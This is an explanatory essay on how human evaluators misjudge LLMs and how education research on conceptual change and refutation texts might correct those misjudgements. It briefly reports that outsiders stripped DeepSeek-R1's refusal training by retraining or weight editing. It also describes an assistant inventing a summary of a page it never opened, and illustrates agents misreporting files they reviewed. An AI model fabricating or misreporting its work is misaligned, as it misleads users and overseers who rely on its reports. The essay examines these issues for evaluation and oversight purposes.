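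| RLHF is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | RLHF changes the weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills |
| LLMs think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks without a human-like mind | Skill at a task does not settle whether there is a mind behind it |

The first distinction probably matters most to evaluators, because it determines what they are judging. Lin cites a system that connected an LLM to genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while LLMs without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Someone who judged the LLM alone would have badly underrated the system.

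Lin collected no data on how many people hold each misconception, so the list is best treated as a set of candidates to test for. Some of the corrections are also open to dispute.

### Two corrections that experts could dispute

Lin argues that RLHF produces a different model, because it adjusts the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. People who think of RLHF as a removable filter usually imagine a neutral model with a layer on top that blocks some of its answers. But the model isn't neutral even before RLHF, since it picks up the values and omissions of its pretraining data. An evaluator who believes the filter theory might see a slanted answer, blame the filter, and assume that the "real" model is fine.

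Critics could use Lin's own case study against part of this correction. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, was trained to refuse politically sensitive questions, and the official app adds separate filters. Independent groups reduced or removed the refusals by training the model further or editing its weights, and they report that it kept most of its abilities. Lin calls the censorship "partly editable". But if outsiders can remove the refusals and keep most of the model's abilities, the naive theory is roughly right that RLHF can be undone, though it is wrong about where the refusals are stored and about the neutral core.

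An evaluator who learns that safety training is part of the model could easily conclude that the training is hard to remove. That new misconception might be more dangerous than the old one when the evaluator is judging whether a developer can safely publish the model's weights.

Lin's correction of the last misconception is disputable for a different reason. Lin says that LLMs lack unified beliefs or intentions, although they show "functional understanding", meaning they can use information appropriately across tasks. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether an observer could infer a single number from a model's answers, treat it as the model's degree of belief, and use it to predict the model's answers to new prompts. They found that highly capable models are "usefully described as holding beliefs", and that this method generally predicts answers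 better for more capable models.

The two positions may be compatible, because Lin accepts words like "belief" for carefully specified functional roles, and a number that predicts answers arguably fills such a role. But an evaluator who had learned only that LLMs have no beliefs would lose a useful way to predict what the best models will do.

The evidence for comparing models to people more broadly is weaker. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast how training a model towards one tendency would change its others. When they told it to assume the changes would follow patterns from human psychology, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.32 with the actual results. The best conditions, which included using no particular theory, did only slightly better, at about 0.35, so none of the approaches predicted the results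 very well.

### Misconceptions in programmers' conversations

In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues looked for misconceptions in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users were talking to a free assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It could only read and write text, so a request to open a web page or run a program suggested that the user was mistaken about what it could do.

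The researchers narrowed down the conversations in four steps:

1. A filter selected 11,429 conversations that were labelled as English and contained code in the programming language Python.
2. A language model checked each one for eight kinds of misconception, with instructions to flag even doubtful cases. A second model rechecked the flagged conversations and kept 957.
3. A third model applied the final definitions, and at least one researcher reviewed each conversation and accepted or rejected its labels.
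4. The researchers removed duplicates and conversations that were partly in other languages, which left 754.

Of these 754 conversations, 450 contained at least one apparent misconception. A few contained more than one, so the numbers below add up to more than 450.

| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The assistant can read web pages | 221 |
| It can calculate like a calculator | 85 |
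| It can run code | 84 |
| It can produce images, sound or other non-text output | 62 |
| It remembers earlier conversations | 8 |
| It can use the person's own computer | 7 |
| It knows about the latest software versions | 6 |
| It will clear the conversation on command | 5 |

The 450 conversations are 60% of those the researchers checked, but models had already picked out the suspicious cases, so 60% is not the share of programmers who have misconceptions. The 450 are about 4% of the original 11,429 conversations. The true share is probably higher, because the screening may have discarded real cases before anyone read them. In an earlier random sample of 500 conversations, the researchers flagged 50, or 10%, using a somewhat different list of misconceptions.

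O'Brien and colleagues inferred all of these beliefs from prompts, without asking any users what they believed. A student who pastes in homework that includes "attach a screenshot" may not have thought about whether the assistant can do this, and someone who asks it to run code may be testing it. The researchers therefore call their findings "potential misconceptions". They also left out requests they could not interpret reliably, such as asking whether a program "works", because the person may not expect the assistant to run it.

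The records give some idea of which false beliefs last. When people asked for images or other non-text output, the assistant said it couldn't help in 62.9% of conversations, and no one made this kind of request in a second conversation. With web pages, it admitted the problem in only 25.3% of conversations, and 18% of users (identified roughly by their internet addresses) tried again in another conversation. In one case the assistant listed "key points" from a page it could not open, and they described a different method from the one on the page. A user who receives a plausible summary has little reason to suspect a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who get a clear refusal may stop using the assistant and disappear from the records, which could also explain the difference.

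### What people conclude from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people directly about their beliefs. They introduced the term "human generalization function" for how people use an LLM's answer to one question to predict its performance on others. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

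Vafa and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how an LLM had answered a different question and let them change their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these examples, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were more likely to. A small language model trained on the results could predict fairly well which pairs would change people's minds. People therefore generalise in consistent ways, so their mistakes will often be consistent too.

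As a result, a stronger model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Someone who recognises the first model's limits will use it only for arithmetic, and it will always be right. If they see the second model solve a multivariable problem, they may trust it with all three subjects. If they then ask the same number of questions in each, it will be right only two thirds of the time.

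To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight LLMs on how well people's expectations matched their performance. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight (0.569) for a person who would use an LLM if they thought it was at least 50% likely to be right, but lowest (0.379) for a person who needed to be 99% sure because mistakes would be serious. Because GPT-4 gets more questions right, people are more confident that it will be right on the questions it gets wrong.

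The evidence for this reversal is limited. The best score at the 99% level was 0.392, from Alpaca, a much weaker model, so GPT-4 was only slightly behind. The researchers also used their language model to estimate what people would believe about each LLM, and no one chose which questions to give GPT-4.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) argues that people expect AI to find the same tasks difficult as humans do. ChatGPT answered 82% of the study's math problems correctly, compared with 67% for people, and it was no more likely to fail on problems that people found hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on those problems, although a problem's difficulty for humans affected these predictions only about half as much as it affected predictions about another person's answers.

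In another of their experiments, people repeatedly assigned mathematics problems to a human or an AI and saw whether the answer was right. The AI got 66% right on both easy and hard problems, while humans got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best choice was to use the AI only for hard problems. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants still chose the AI for both types if it had a name and a human-like style, compared with 15% if the researchers had presented it as a "black box". Experience with a system doesn't always correct people's misconceptions about it, and the way a developer presents the system can make those misconceptions more likely to persist.

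A larger experiment with 577 people found less evidence of this habit. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, then asked how much they would pay to use it for a chance to win 50 cents. People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21. But people who saw errors on simple diagrams bid almost as much as those who saw errors on complex ones (23 and 25 cents), and the difference was not statistically significant. The diagrams were all of one kind and appeared roughly in order of difficulty, which is rare in practice and may have made the pattern of errors easy to learn.

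### Errors in both directions, and errors that go out of date

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes "over-perception" of an AI system's ability from "under-perception". A person who expects AI to find the same things difficult as humans do can make both errors, trusting it too much with tasks that are easy for humans and too little with tasks that are hard for them.

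People might, for example, overrate a system's vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting tangled loops in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%. Someone who had seen GPT-5.5 write working software would probably not have predicted such a low score.

Old test results can make people underrate a system. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of PhD-level questions, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 about 8%, according to *Scientists built the hardest AI test in history*. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini 3 later scored 48.4%. An evaluator who remembers only the first results holds a belief that was once accurate but is now badly wrong. The result on tangled loops may soon be out of date too.

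A belief can also be right about one product and wrong about another. In 2023, OpenAI let GPT-4 run Python code, at first only as an option for paying subscribers. Someone who expected a chat assistant to run code could therefore have been right about their own ChatGPT account and wrong about WildChat on the same day, even though both used GPT-4. Any list of misconceptions needs to specify the product, the version and the date.

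Even an evaluator with current information can confuse what a system can do with what it does reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

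Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors at random, will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. An evaluator who approves the system for unsupervised work after seeing one correct answer may not have considered this. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong and where failure would look absurd to people, so the figures do not measure how often models fail at everyday tasks.

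### Three ways to test for misconceptions

A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test in which each wrong answer matches a known misconception. The best-known one, the Force Concept Inventory, tests students' ideas about force and motion. Test writers usually take the wrong answers from interviews or open questions, so that the options reflect what people actually believe. An item about AI could use Lin's misconception about memory:

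*On Monday you tell a chat assistant your daughter's name. On Friday, in a new conversation, it uses her name. The developer has not retrained the model since Monday. What is the most likely explanation?*

- *A. The model learned the name while you were talking to it.*
- *B. The product saved the name outside the model and added it to Friday's conversation.*
- *C. It was a lucky guess, because an assistant cannot carry anything over between conversations.*
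- *D. The name was in the model's training data.*

The correct answer is B. Option A fits the belief that models learn from every chat, C fits the belief that they remember nothing, and D fits a confusion between training data and stored user data. If most of the wrong answers are A, the evaluators probably share a misconception and are not guessing. A refutation text, which states a false belief and explains why it is wrong, could then address it.

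People can also choose the right answer for a bad reason. A two-tier question checks for this by asking for an answer and then for the reason behind it:

*The specifications of a chat assistant list no web access. You give it a link to a software manual, and it replies with a confident summary. Can you rely on the summary to match what the page says today? (Yes or no.) Why?*

- *A. The assistant opened the page before it answered.*
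- *B. It can write a plausible summary from its training data and the words in the link, without opening the page.*
- *C. Its training data contains the current version of every web page.*
- *D. AI systems always make up their summaries.*

The correct answer is "no" with reason B. Someone who answers "no" with reason D would pass a yes-or-no test, but would also reject an accurate summary from an assistant that had opened the page.

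A prediction test asks evaluators what a system will do on cases they haven't seen, and then compares their answers with what it does. The survey by Vafa and colleagues used the first half of this method. Since reliability matters as well as ability, an item should ask about repeated attempts:

*The assistant has correctly counted the mugs without steam in one photograph. Here is a similar photograph. If we ask the assistant the same question about it ten times, how many of its answers will be correct?*

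The tester then runs the system ten times. If it gets six right, an evaluator who said nine overrated it by three, and one who said four underrated it by two. The average over many items shows whether a person expects too much or too little. A developer can use the same test to check a briefing, and can update the test for a new version by running the system again.

A person with a false theory of an AI system may predict its behavior well in familiar cases and then fail in unfamiliar ones. A prediction test should therefore include cases where the likely misconceptions lead to different predictions from the truth. Prediction tests are also limited because a tester can only run the current system, while evaluators in RLHF need to predict the finished one.

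### Who decides what counts as correct

In practice, whoever writes the test decides what counts as correct. Lin wrote the six corrections alone, O'Brien and colleagues labelled the conversations themselves, and Vafa and colleagues relied on the answer keys of existing tests. Even expert answer keys contain mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. If a prediction test used one of these questions, an evaluator who rightly expected a model to solve it could be marked wrong.

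Experts also disagree about what counts as a misconception. Three members of O'Brien's team labelled the same 30 conversations and reached an agreement score of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed, for example, about whether asking for an equation meant treating the assistant as a calculator. After they discussed the cases and changed that definition, their score rose to 0.72. They had already dropped the categories that caused the most trouble in an earlier round. Doing the same would be sensible for anyone who writes a test for evaluators.

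The tester can settle most disagreements about behaviour by running the system. The developer's documentation should settle questions about a product's features, and someone else can usually check the answer. Questions about how a system works inside are harder, but splitting them up often helps. Separate items could cover whether RLHF changes the model's weights and whether later training can undo its effects. An item on beliefs could cover what the model will say next, which Lin and Smolin and Wilder could agree on even if they disagreed about the word "belief".

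If informed experts still disagree, the test should not count either answer as a misconception. Otherwise, a developer could "correct" evaluators for holding a view that some of those experts share.

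## Which teaching methods revise a naive theory

Once a test shows that evaluators share a belief that informed experts agree is false, someone has to teach them a more accurate one. Education researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in science lessons. Students arrive with explanations of motion, heat and living things formed from everyday experience, and they often learn the textbook answer without giving up those explanations. Researchers call it conceptual change when students revise the explanation itself.

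How to revise a naive theory depends on what a misconception is, and researchers disagree about that. Aleknavičiūtė, Lehtinen and Södervik (2023), in *Thirty years of conceptual change research in biology*, cite a review of 245 articles that found 86 at least slightly different models of conceptual change. Three accounts are worth detailing because each leads to a different kind of lesson.

### A theory, a set of fragments or a wrong category

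Some researchers think that a misconception usually belongs to a coherent theory. Sinatra and Broughton (2011), in *Bridging Reading Comprehension and Conceptual Change in Science Education*, describe the psychologist Stella Vosniadou's work with young children who believe that the Earth is flat. The belief fits the children's other ideas, since the ground looks flat and things placed on a ball fall off when it turns. When a teacher tells them that the Earth is round, some fit this into their theory by concluding that it is round like a pancake. To picture people living on the far side of a sphere, they would also have to change their idea of gravity, because "down" would no longer be the same direction everywhere.

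The education researcher Andrea diSessa argues that everyday knowledge of physics is much less organised than a theory. People pick up many small intuitive ideas from experience, called phenomenological primitives or "p-prims", and use them wherever they seem to fit. One such idea is that a thing has a stronger effect when it is closer. This works well for fires and loudspeakers, but many people also use it to explain the seasons, and say that summer is warm because the Earth is nearer to the Sun. The Earth is actually nearest to the Sun in early January, and the tilt of its axis causes the seasons. A teacher who tried to get rid of the idea that closer means stronger would do harm, because it is right most of the time.

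The psychologist Michelene Chi thinks that many misconceptions come from putting a thing in the wrong category. People talk about heat as if it were a substance that a coat keeps in and an open window lets out. In physics, heat is a process in which energy passes between huge numbers of moving particles. Someone who thinks of heat as a substance can learn many facts about it and still fit them all into the wrong category. Such mistakes are hard to correct because people rarely encounter the right category in everyday life.

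These accounts predict different patterns of answers. If someone holds a coherent theory, their answers to different questions should agree. If they are using fragments, their answer may change with the wording, and a reminder that Australia has summer in December might be enough to change what they say about the seasons. A wrong category should produce the same kind of mistake on several topics. Sinatra and Broughton see merit in both the theory and fragment accounts, and suggest that one person can have coherent knowledge of some topics and scattered ideas about others.

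A misconception about AI could fit any of the three. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect AI to struggle with problems that humans find hard. Someone might expect this because they have a theory that the system has a human-like mind. They might instead be using a rule that works well for people, such as that anyone who can do calculus can do fractions. Or they might have categorized the system as a person. A single wrong prediction is compatible with all three explanations, so a developer would have to ask about several different tasks to find out which one applies.

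### When people give up a theory

The best-known description of how people abandon a theory comes from Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982), in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*. They took their ideas from philosophers of science, who had studied how scientists replace one theory with another, and proposed that a student usually needs to meet four conditions:

- **Dissatisfaction.** The student has met problems that the old idea can't solve, and no longer believes that a small repair will fix it.
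- **Intelligibility.** The student understands the new idea well enough to picture how things would work if it were true.
- **Plausibility.** The new idea looks able to solve the problems, and it fits with other things the student believes.
- **Fruitfulness.** The new idea also promises to explain other things or open up new questions.

Posner and colleagues illustrated the conditions with interviews about special relativity, Einstein's theory that observers moving relative to one another measure different times and lengths. They spoke to several physics instructors and to college students who had finished a unit on the theory. One student thought that time "only goes at one rate". She read an explanation of why two clocks would show different times, but she still couldn't say that absolute time was false. She compared the readings to potential energy, whose value depends on where you set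 zero. This let her accept the result while still believing in a single universal time.

One of the course's tutors did something similar with length. He accepted that a moving rod looks shorter but treated this as a matter of perception, because someone travelling with the rod had "a little more right" to say what was really happening to it. He could find each part of the theory intelligible without finding the whole plausible. Posner and colleagues warn that people can apply the formulas of special relativity without changing their ideas about space and time, so both teacher and student may wrongly think the student has understood.

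Students who have no grounds for finding a theory plausible can also accept it because a book or teacher says it is true. Posner and colleagues regard this as a non-rational basis for changing one's mind. A developer's briefing that only lists facts about its system would work the same way. That may be enough for a fact the evaluator could look up, such as a car's turning circle. For a claim about how the system works, it leaves evaluators dependent on the developer and unable to notice when the developer is wrong.

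The four conditions also suggest that a single session will often be too short. Posner and colleagues expect students to accept part of a new theory first and adjust their other ideas gradually, with "many false starts and mistakes."

### A lesson that creates conflict

If a misconception is a coherent theory, a teacher has to show students that the theory fails. The usual method is cognitive conflict, in which students meet a result that they can't explain. One common form is predict-observe-explain, which science teachers have used for several decades, according to Koyunlu Ünlü (2024), in *Effect of the Predict-Observe-Explain (POE) Strategy on Achievement in Science Education*. Many students believe that a bulb uses up electric current, so a lesson might go like this:

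1. The teacher connects a battery, a bulb and two current meters in a single loop, with one meter on each side of the bulb. Students write down what each meter will show and why. Those who think the bulb uses up current predict a lower reading on the far side.
2. The teacher switches on the circuit, and both meters show the same reading.
3. Students try to explain why their prediction was wrong. The teacher then explains that charge keeps moving around the loop, a bit like a bicycle chain, and that the bulb takes energy from it without using up any charge.
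4. Students predict what will happen in a new case, such as whether the second of two identical bulbs in the loop will be dimmer than the first. (It won't be.)

Students need to write their predictions down, because otherwise it is easy for them to believe afterwards that they had expected the result.

But students can see the result and keep their theory. Posner and colleagues list several ways students do this. In this case, a student could decide that the meters are faulty, that the experiment has nothing to do with their own idea, or that school physics doesn't apply to the real world. They could also try to fit the result into the theory, perhaps by supposing that the bulb uses too little current for the meters to detect. To become dissatisfied with their theory, students must understand why the result contradicts it, think that they need to reconcile the two, care about being consistent,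 and see their attempts to reconcile them fail. Posner and colleagues think it is unlikely that all four will happen.

One student in their interviews did take an anomaly seriously. He knew that certain short-lived particles last longer in experiments than Newton's physics predicts, and that Einstein's theory gives the right figure. But he was so ready to accept strange results that he wasn't troubled by a mistaken one of his own. An evaluator who has learned that AI systems often surprise people could become uncritical in the same way.

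A developer can turn a prediction test into a lesson by showing evaluators what the system did and asking them to explain where their predictions went wrong. An evaluator who expected ten correct answers out of ten and then sees six has good reason to doubt their idea of the system's reliability. They could still blame unusually difficult questions, so the developer should include enough different cases to make that explanation unconvincing.

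### A lesson that builds on sound intuitions

diSessa's account suggests that teachers should start from something students already understand correctly. Of 21 high-school students whom Brown and Clement interviewed, none of whom had studied physics, 14 thought that a table does not push up on a book lying on it. Most people do accept that a spring pushes back against a hand. Stephens and Clement describe how a teacher can use "bridging analogies" to get from a case that students understand (the anchor) to the one they find difficult (the target):

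1. Students press down on a spring and agree that it pushes back.
2. The teacher asks about a book resting on the spring, with no hand involved.
3. The teacher puts the book on a thin board that visibly bends, and asks whether the board pushes up in the way the spring did.
4. The teacher moves on to the solid table. If students object that a table doesn't bend, the teacher explains that it does, by an amount too small to see, because the bonds between its atoms act like very stiff springs.

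The lesson mainly helps make the new theory intelligible and plausible, by giving students a way to picture how a rigid object could push. They never have to see their own theory fail. If many students accept that the board pushes but not that the table does, the step was too large, and the teacher can add another case between the two. Clement (1993), in *Using bridging analogies and anchoring intuitions to deal with students' preconceptions*, tried such lessons in three areas of mechanics, and the students gained much more than a comparison group.

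A briefing could use the same approach with evaluators who expect AI to find the same things difficult as people do. The anchor might be a pocket calculator, which multiplies long numbers instantly but can't follow a children's story. Next could come a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else, followed by a language model that solves a hard mathematics problem but fails to count objects in a picture. Evaluators could keep their sound judgment of what people find difficult and would only have to stop applying it to machines, as they already do with calculators.

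### A lesson about categories

If students have put something in the wrong category, more facts about it are unlikely to help until they have a better category to put it in. For heat, they need to understand what Chi calls an emergent process, where many parts affect one another and no single part produces the overall result. A lesson might go like this:

1. The teacher contrasts two kinds of process. When a builder puts up a wall, someone controls the work from start to finish. When a traffic jam forms, each driver only reacts to the cars nearby.
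2. Students look at the traffic jam more closely and find that it can move backwards along the road while every car in it moves forwards. They learn that the whole can behave differently from its parts.
3. They sort new examples into the two categories and give their reasons.
4. Only now does the teacher introduce heat. Particles collide, and energy can pass either way in a single collision, but over a very large number of collisions more of it passes from the hot side to the cold side.
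5. Students explain something that would be puzzling if heat were a substance, such as why a drill goes on heating a piece of metal for as long as it turns, without any store of heat running out.

More than half of this lesson has nothing to do with heat, so it is a slow way to correct one belief. But the same category also helps students understand other topics, including evolution, which Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues mention as a theory that people can't understand if they see it as a single event with a direct cause.

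Category training is probably the riskiest of the three methods for a briefing about AI, because the teacher has to know the right category. Experts agree on what kind of thing heat is, but not on whether a language model is the kind of thing that has beliefs, so a developer who taught evaluators either view would be taking a side. A safer lesson would cover the difference between a fixed fact and a process that involves chance. An evaluator who thinks a system either "knows" an answer or doesn't will expect the same answer every time, and could learn from dice or weather forecasts why one correct answer is weak evidence that the system will answer correctly again.

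### How much these lessons help

Researchers usually report the effect of such lessons as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations:

g = J × (M_lesson − M_comparison) / SD

M_lesson and M_comparison are the two averages, and SD is the typical spread of scores within the groups. J corrects for small samples and is only slightly below 1 (about 0.98 for two groups of 20 students). If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of about five points.

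Pacaci and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of conceptual change strategies in science education*, combined 218 studies with 18,051 students and found an average effect size (g) of 1.10. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who had one of these lessons did better than about 86% of the comparison group. Successful studies are more likely to get published, which can inflate the average. Adjusting for this lowered the effect size to 0.93, still very large for education research, which puts the average student above about 82% of the comparison group.

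The average was 1.10 for cognitive conflict, 1.06 for bridging and 0.88 for category training. We can't rank the methods by these averages, because they come from different sets of studies, with different topics and tests. They also don't show which account of misconceptions is right, since lessons based on all three did well. Lessons often combine the methods. For example, the lesson about the bulb creates a conflict and then uses a bicycle chain as an analogy.

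Results also varied widely from study to study. The overall average is fairly certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.19, but one lesson that a developer designs for evaluators could produce a result far above or below that average.

Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues also found large effects in biology, but the size of these effects depended strongly on the number of participants and on publication bias. The most effective lessons covered simpler subjects, such as the heart and blood vessels. A language model is much more complex, and evaluators can't look inside it as easily as students can look at a diagram of the heart.

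### Refutation texts

All of the lessons above need a teacher, some time and a discussion, and a developer may have to brief hundreds of evaluators who work online. A refutation text is much cheaper. The writer states a common misconception, says that it is wrong, and then explains what is right. Here is an illustration for evaluators who judge AI agents, which no one has tested:

> *Many people think that an AI agent's final report is a record of what it did, like a receipt from a shop. This is wrong. The model writes its report in the same way that it writes any other text, and nothing guarantees that the report matches the work. An agent may claim to have reviewed every file when it left some of them unopened. The record you need is the log, which separate software saves each time the agent opens a file or runs a command. The report can help you decide what to look for, but check it against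 the log before you rely on it.*

An ordinary explanatory text could contain everything after the second sentence, but it would leave readers to notice for themselves that the explanation contradicts their beliefs, and many wouldn't. The unopened file is meant to create dissatisfaction, and the comparison between a report and a log makes the alternative intelligible. The last sentence guards against a new misconception, because an evaluator who decided that agents' reports are always false would judge honest ones unfairly.

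Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, think refutation texts work mainly through co-activation. This idea comes from a theory of memory in which people never delete what they have learned. When readers meet the misconception and the correction close together, both are active in their minds at once, and they can see that the two conflict. The explanation then makes the correct idea more likely to come to mind next time. The old belief stays in memory, which affects how long the correction lasts.

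Danielson and colleagues combined 76 studies with 294 measured effects and 10,265 participants. Each study compared a refutation text with another kind of text about the same subject, and nearly all assigned readers at random. The average effect on correct beliefs was g = 0.37 when researchers compared scores after reading, and 0.36 when they compared changes from before to after. Refutation texts also reduced false beliefs, with an effect of about the same size. An earlier meta-analysis by Schroeder and Kucera (2022) found a similar average effect of 0.41 across 44 comparisons.

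The average person who read a refutation text did better than about 64% of those who read the other text (g = 0.37). The figure for conceptual change lessons is higher, at 86%, but the two can't be compared directly because the comparison groups learned in different ways.

Suppose that, on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, students average 50 after an ordinary lesson, 57 after a clear explanatory text and 61 after a refutation text. The refutation text then has an effect of about 1.1 compared with the ordinary lesson, but only about 0.4 compared with the explanatory text. The first effect may be larger partly because the ordinary lesson hardly mentions the misconception, or because the lesson with the refutation text had more time, a keener teacher or a test that suited it better. Comparing the refutation text with another text removes most of these differences, so it mainly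 measures the benefit of stating and rejecting the misconception.

The biology studies support this explanation. When Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues compared different methods with traditional teaching, refutation texts were the most effective single method. So the evidence doesn't show that texts are only a third as good as lessons. Only a direct comparison could show whether a developer could replace lessons with texts.

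### How reliable is the average?

Danielson and colleagues tested 26 factors that might make refutation texts more or less effective, including the subject, the length of the text, the readers' education and the type of test, and none made a statistically significant difference. They conclude that refutation texts work consistently, probably because of their three-part structure.

This conclusion is stronger than their results justify. The average effect for correct beliefs after reading had a 95% prediction interval from −0.53 to 1.26, the range where the true effect in a new study would probably fall. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a fifth of them would be below zero. Something is causing this variation, but none of the 26 moderators explains it. Danielson and colleagues accept that they may have had too few studies to detect some moderators' influence.

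One of Danielson and colleagues' results also fits poorly with the theory of co-activation, which holds that refutation texts work by bringing a false belief to mind beside the correct one. If that is how they work, they should help most when readers hold the false belief. Danielson and colleagues expected to find this, but the average effect was about the same in studies that excluded people with very accurate beliefs (0.36 after reading) as in studies that let everyone take part (0.38). Differences in how well the texts held together did not predict their effects either, which gives some support to the researchers' view that structure matters more than style. But finding no moderators can't establish what happens in a reader's memory, and they recommend that future studies measure working memory.

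The results are least clear for the conditions most like an online briefing. Only a handful of studies took place outside a course and with no teacher or researcher present. In these, the average effect was 0.24 for scores after reading, with a confidence interval that included zero (−0.09 to 0.58), and 0.58 for changes in score (0.19 to 0.97). With so few studies, a developer can't assume that evaluators reading alone on a website will benefit as much as students did in supervised experiments.

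Refutation texts had almost no effect on attitudes in the seven studies that measured them (0.08, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.28). Danielson and colleagues had hoped that people would feel more positive about a subject after a correction. But a developer who wants to know what evaluators value should prefer a text that corrects their beliefs without changing their attitudes. Seven studies aren't enough to be sure that refutation texts leave attitudes unchanged, and attitudes to vaccines or modified food may differ from attitudes to an AI product.

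### Objections to the evidence

Zengilowski and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research on refutation texts and were much less impressed by it. One of their objections, according to Danielson and colleagues, was that researchers had studied too few topics. Newton's physics, genetically modified food, evolution, energy, the seasons and vaccines accounted for nearly half of the articles. In reply, Danielson and colleagues compared four scientific fields and found average effects from 0.34 in social science to 0.54 in physics. The differences between fields were not significant, nor was the difference between controversial topics and others.

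This answer is reasonable for science teaching but less reassuring for briefings about AI, because the comparison did not include computing as a separate field. Researchers can also refine a text about seasons or evolution over many years because the facts stay the same, whereas a text about what a chat assistant can do may be wrong after the next update. Even a well-written refutation would then teach evaluators a misconception.

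Zengilowski and colleagues also objected to the way researchers use pretests. Only 14% of the articles they reviewed had tested people solely after reading. A pretest question about whether the Earth is nearer to the Sun in summer may bring the misconception to mind and start the process the text is supposed to start, so some of the benefit could come from the test.

Danielson and colleagues respond that the average effects are similar for scores after reading (0.37) and for changes in score (0.36). This is only a partial answer, as they acknowledge, because 98 of the 222 effects on correct beliefs in the first average came from studies whose readers had also taken a pretest. An experiment by Jin and colleagues provides a better answer. Some readers of each type of text took a pretest and others didn't. The pretest helped, but refutation texts still worked better than ordinary ones.

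A prediction test given before the briefing might also make the briefing more effective, which would help the developer. But a briefing that worked after such a test may work less well without one.

Publication bias is a problem for every average of this kind. Danielson and colleagues searched for unpublished work, which supplied 18 of their 71 articles, and their statistical tests found little sign of bias. Even so, the average change in score was 0.40 in published studies and 0.22 in unpublished ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only ten unpublished studies, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The gap was smaller for scores after reading (0.39 published, 0.31 unpublished). It is sensible to expect a benefit somewhat below the headline figure.

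A more serious objection is that, as Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues found, a "striking number" of biology studies tested only whether students had added to their knowledge, not whether they had reorganised it. A student can learn to write that a bulb doesn't use up current and still expect the second bulb in a loop to be dimmer, so the lesson will look successful if students are tested only on that statement.

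Danielson and colleagues found similar effects with open questions (0.39) and with formats such as multiple choice (0.45). But a student can repeat a memorised explanation in an essay too, so a longer answer doesn't necessarily show that the student has revised a naive theory. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions can detect a real change if each one sets the correct idea against common misconceptions, as a concept inventory does.

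Danielson and colleagues acknowledge that a text may correct a single statement and leave the theory behind it unchanged. In their example, someone who learns that COVID-19 vaccines don't cause infertility may treat this as an isolated fact and understand viruses no better. A text about the greenhouse effect can do more, because the effect is central to how global warming works, and correcting a mistake about it may change how the reader understands the whole subject. Most researchers in the field think people need longer lessons with discussion to revise more deeply rooted ideas, such as what science is. Danielson and colleagues left interactive lessons out of their analysis, so their figures don't show how much discussion would add, but they see refutation texts as a useful starting point for it.

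The illustration about agents' reports corrects the belief that those reports can be trusted without checking, but it doesn't mention a related belief about reasoning. An evaluator could read it, start checking reports against logs, and still believe that a model's step-by-step reasoning faithfully records how it reached its answer. Both beliefs come from the theory that a system's words about itself directly show what happens inside it. A developer could find out whether the theory had changed by following the briefing with questions like those of Levy and colleagues about which sentences in a reasoning text matter.

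## What remains of a misconception after it has been corrected

An evaluator can understand a correction, agree with it and still fall back on the old belief while working. Under the theory of co-activation, this can happen because the old belief stays in memory. Psychologists have looked for the old belief by asking people to answer quickly, which leaves them little time to correct themselves, and by retesting them some time after a correction.

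### Quick answers to science questions

In 2012 the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 college students to judge 200 short statements about science as true or false, as fast as they could. They wrote four statements for each idea, so that the wording stayed almost the same while the relation between science and intuition changed:

| Statement | Intuition | Science |
|---|---|---|
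| Rocks are composed of matter | True | True |
| Numbers are composed of matter | False | False |
| Fire is composed of matter | True | False |
| Air is composed of matter | False | True |

According to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*, students took almost half a second longer, on average, over statements where science contradicts intuition, and made more mistakes on them. Shtulman and Harrington (2016) report in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* that the conflict showed up for 86% of the 50 ideas in the study.

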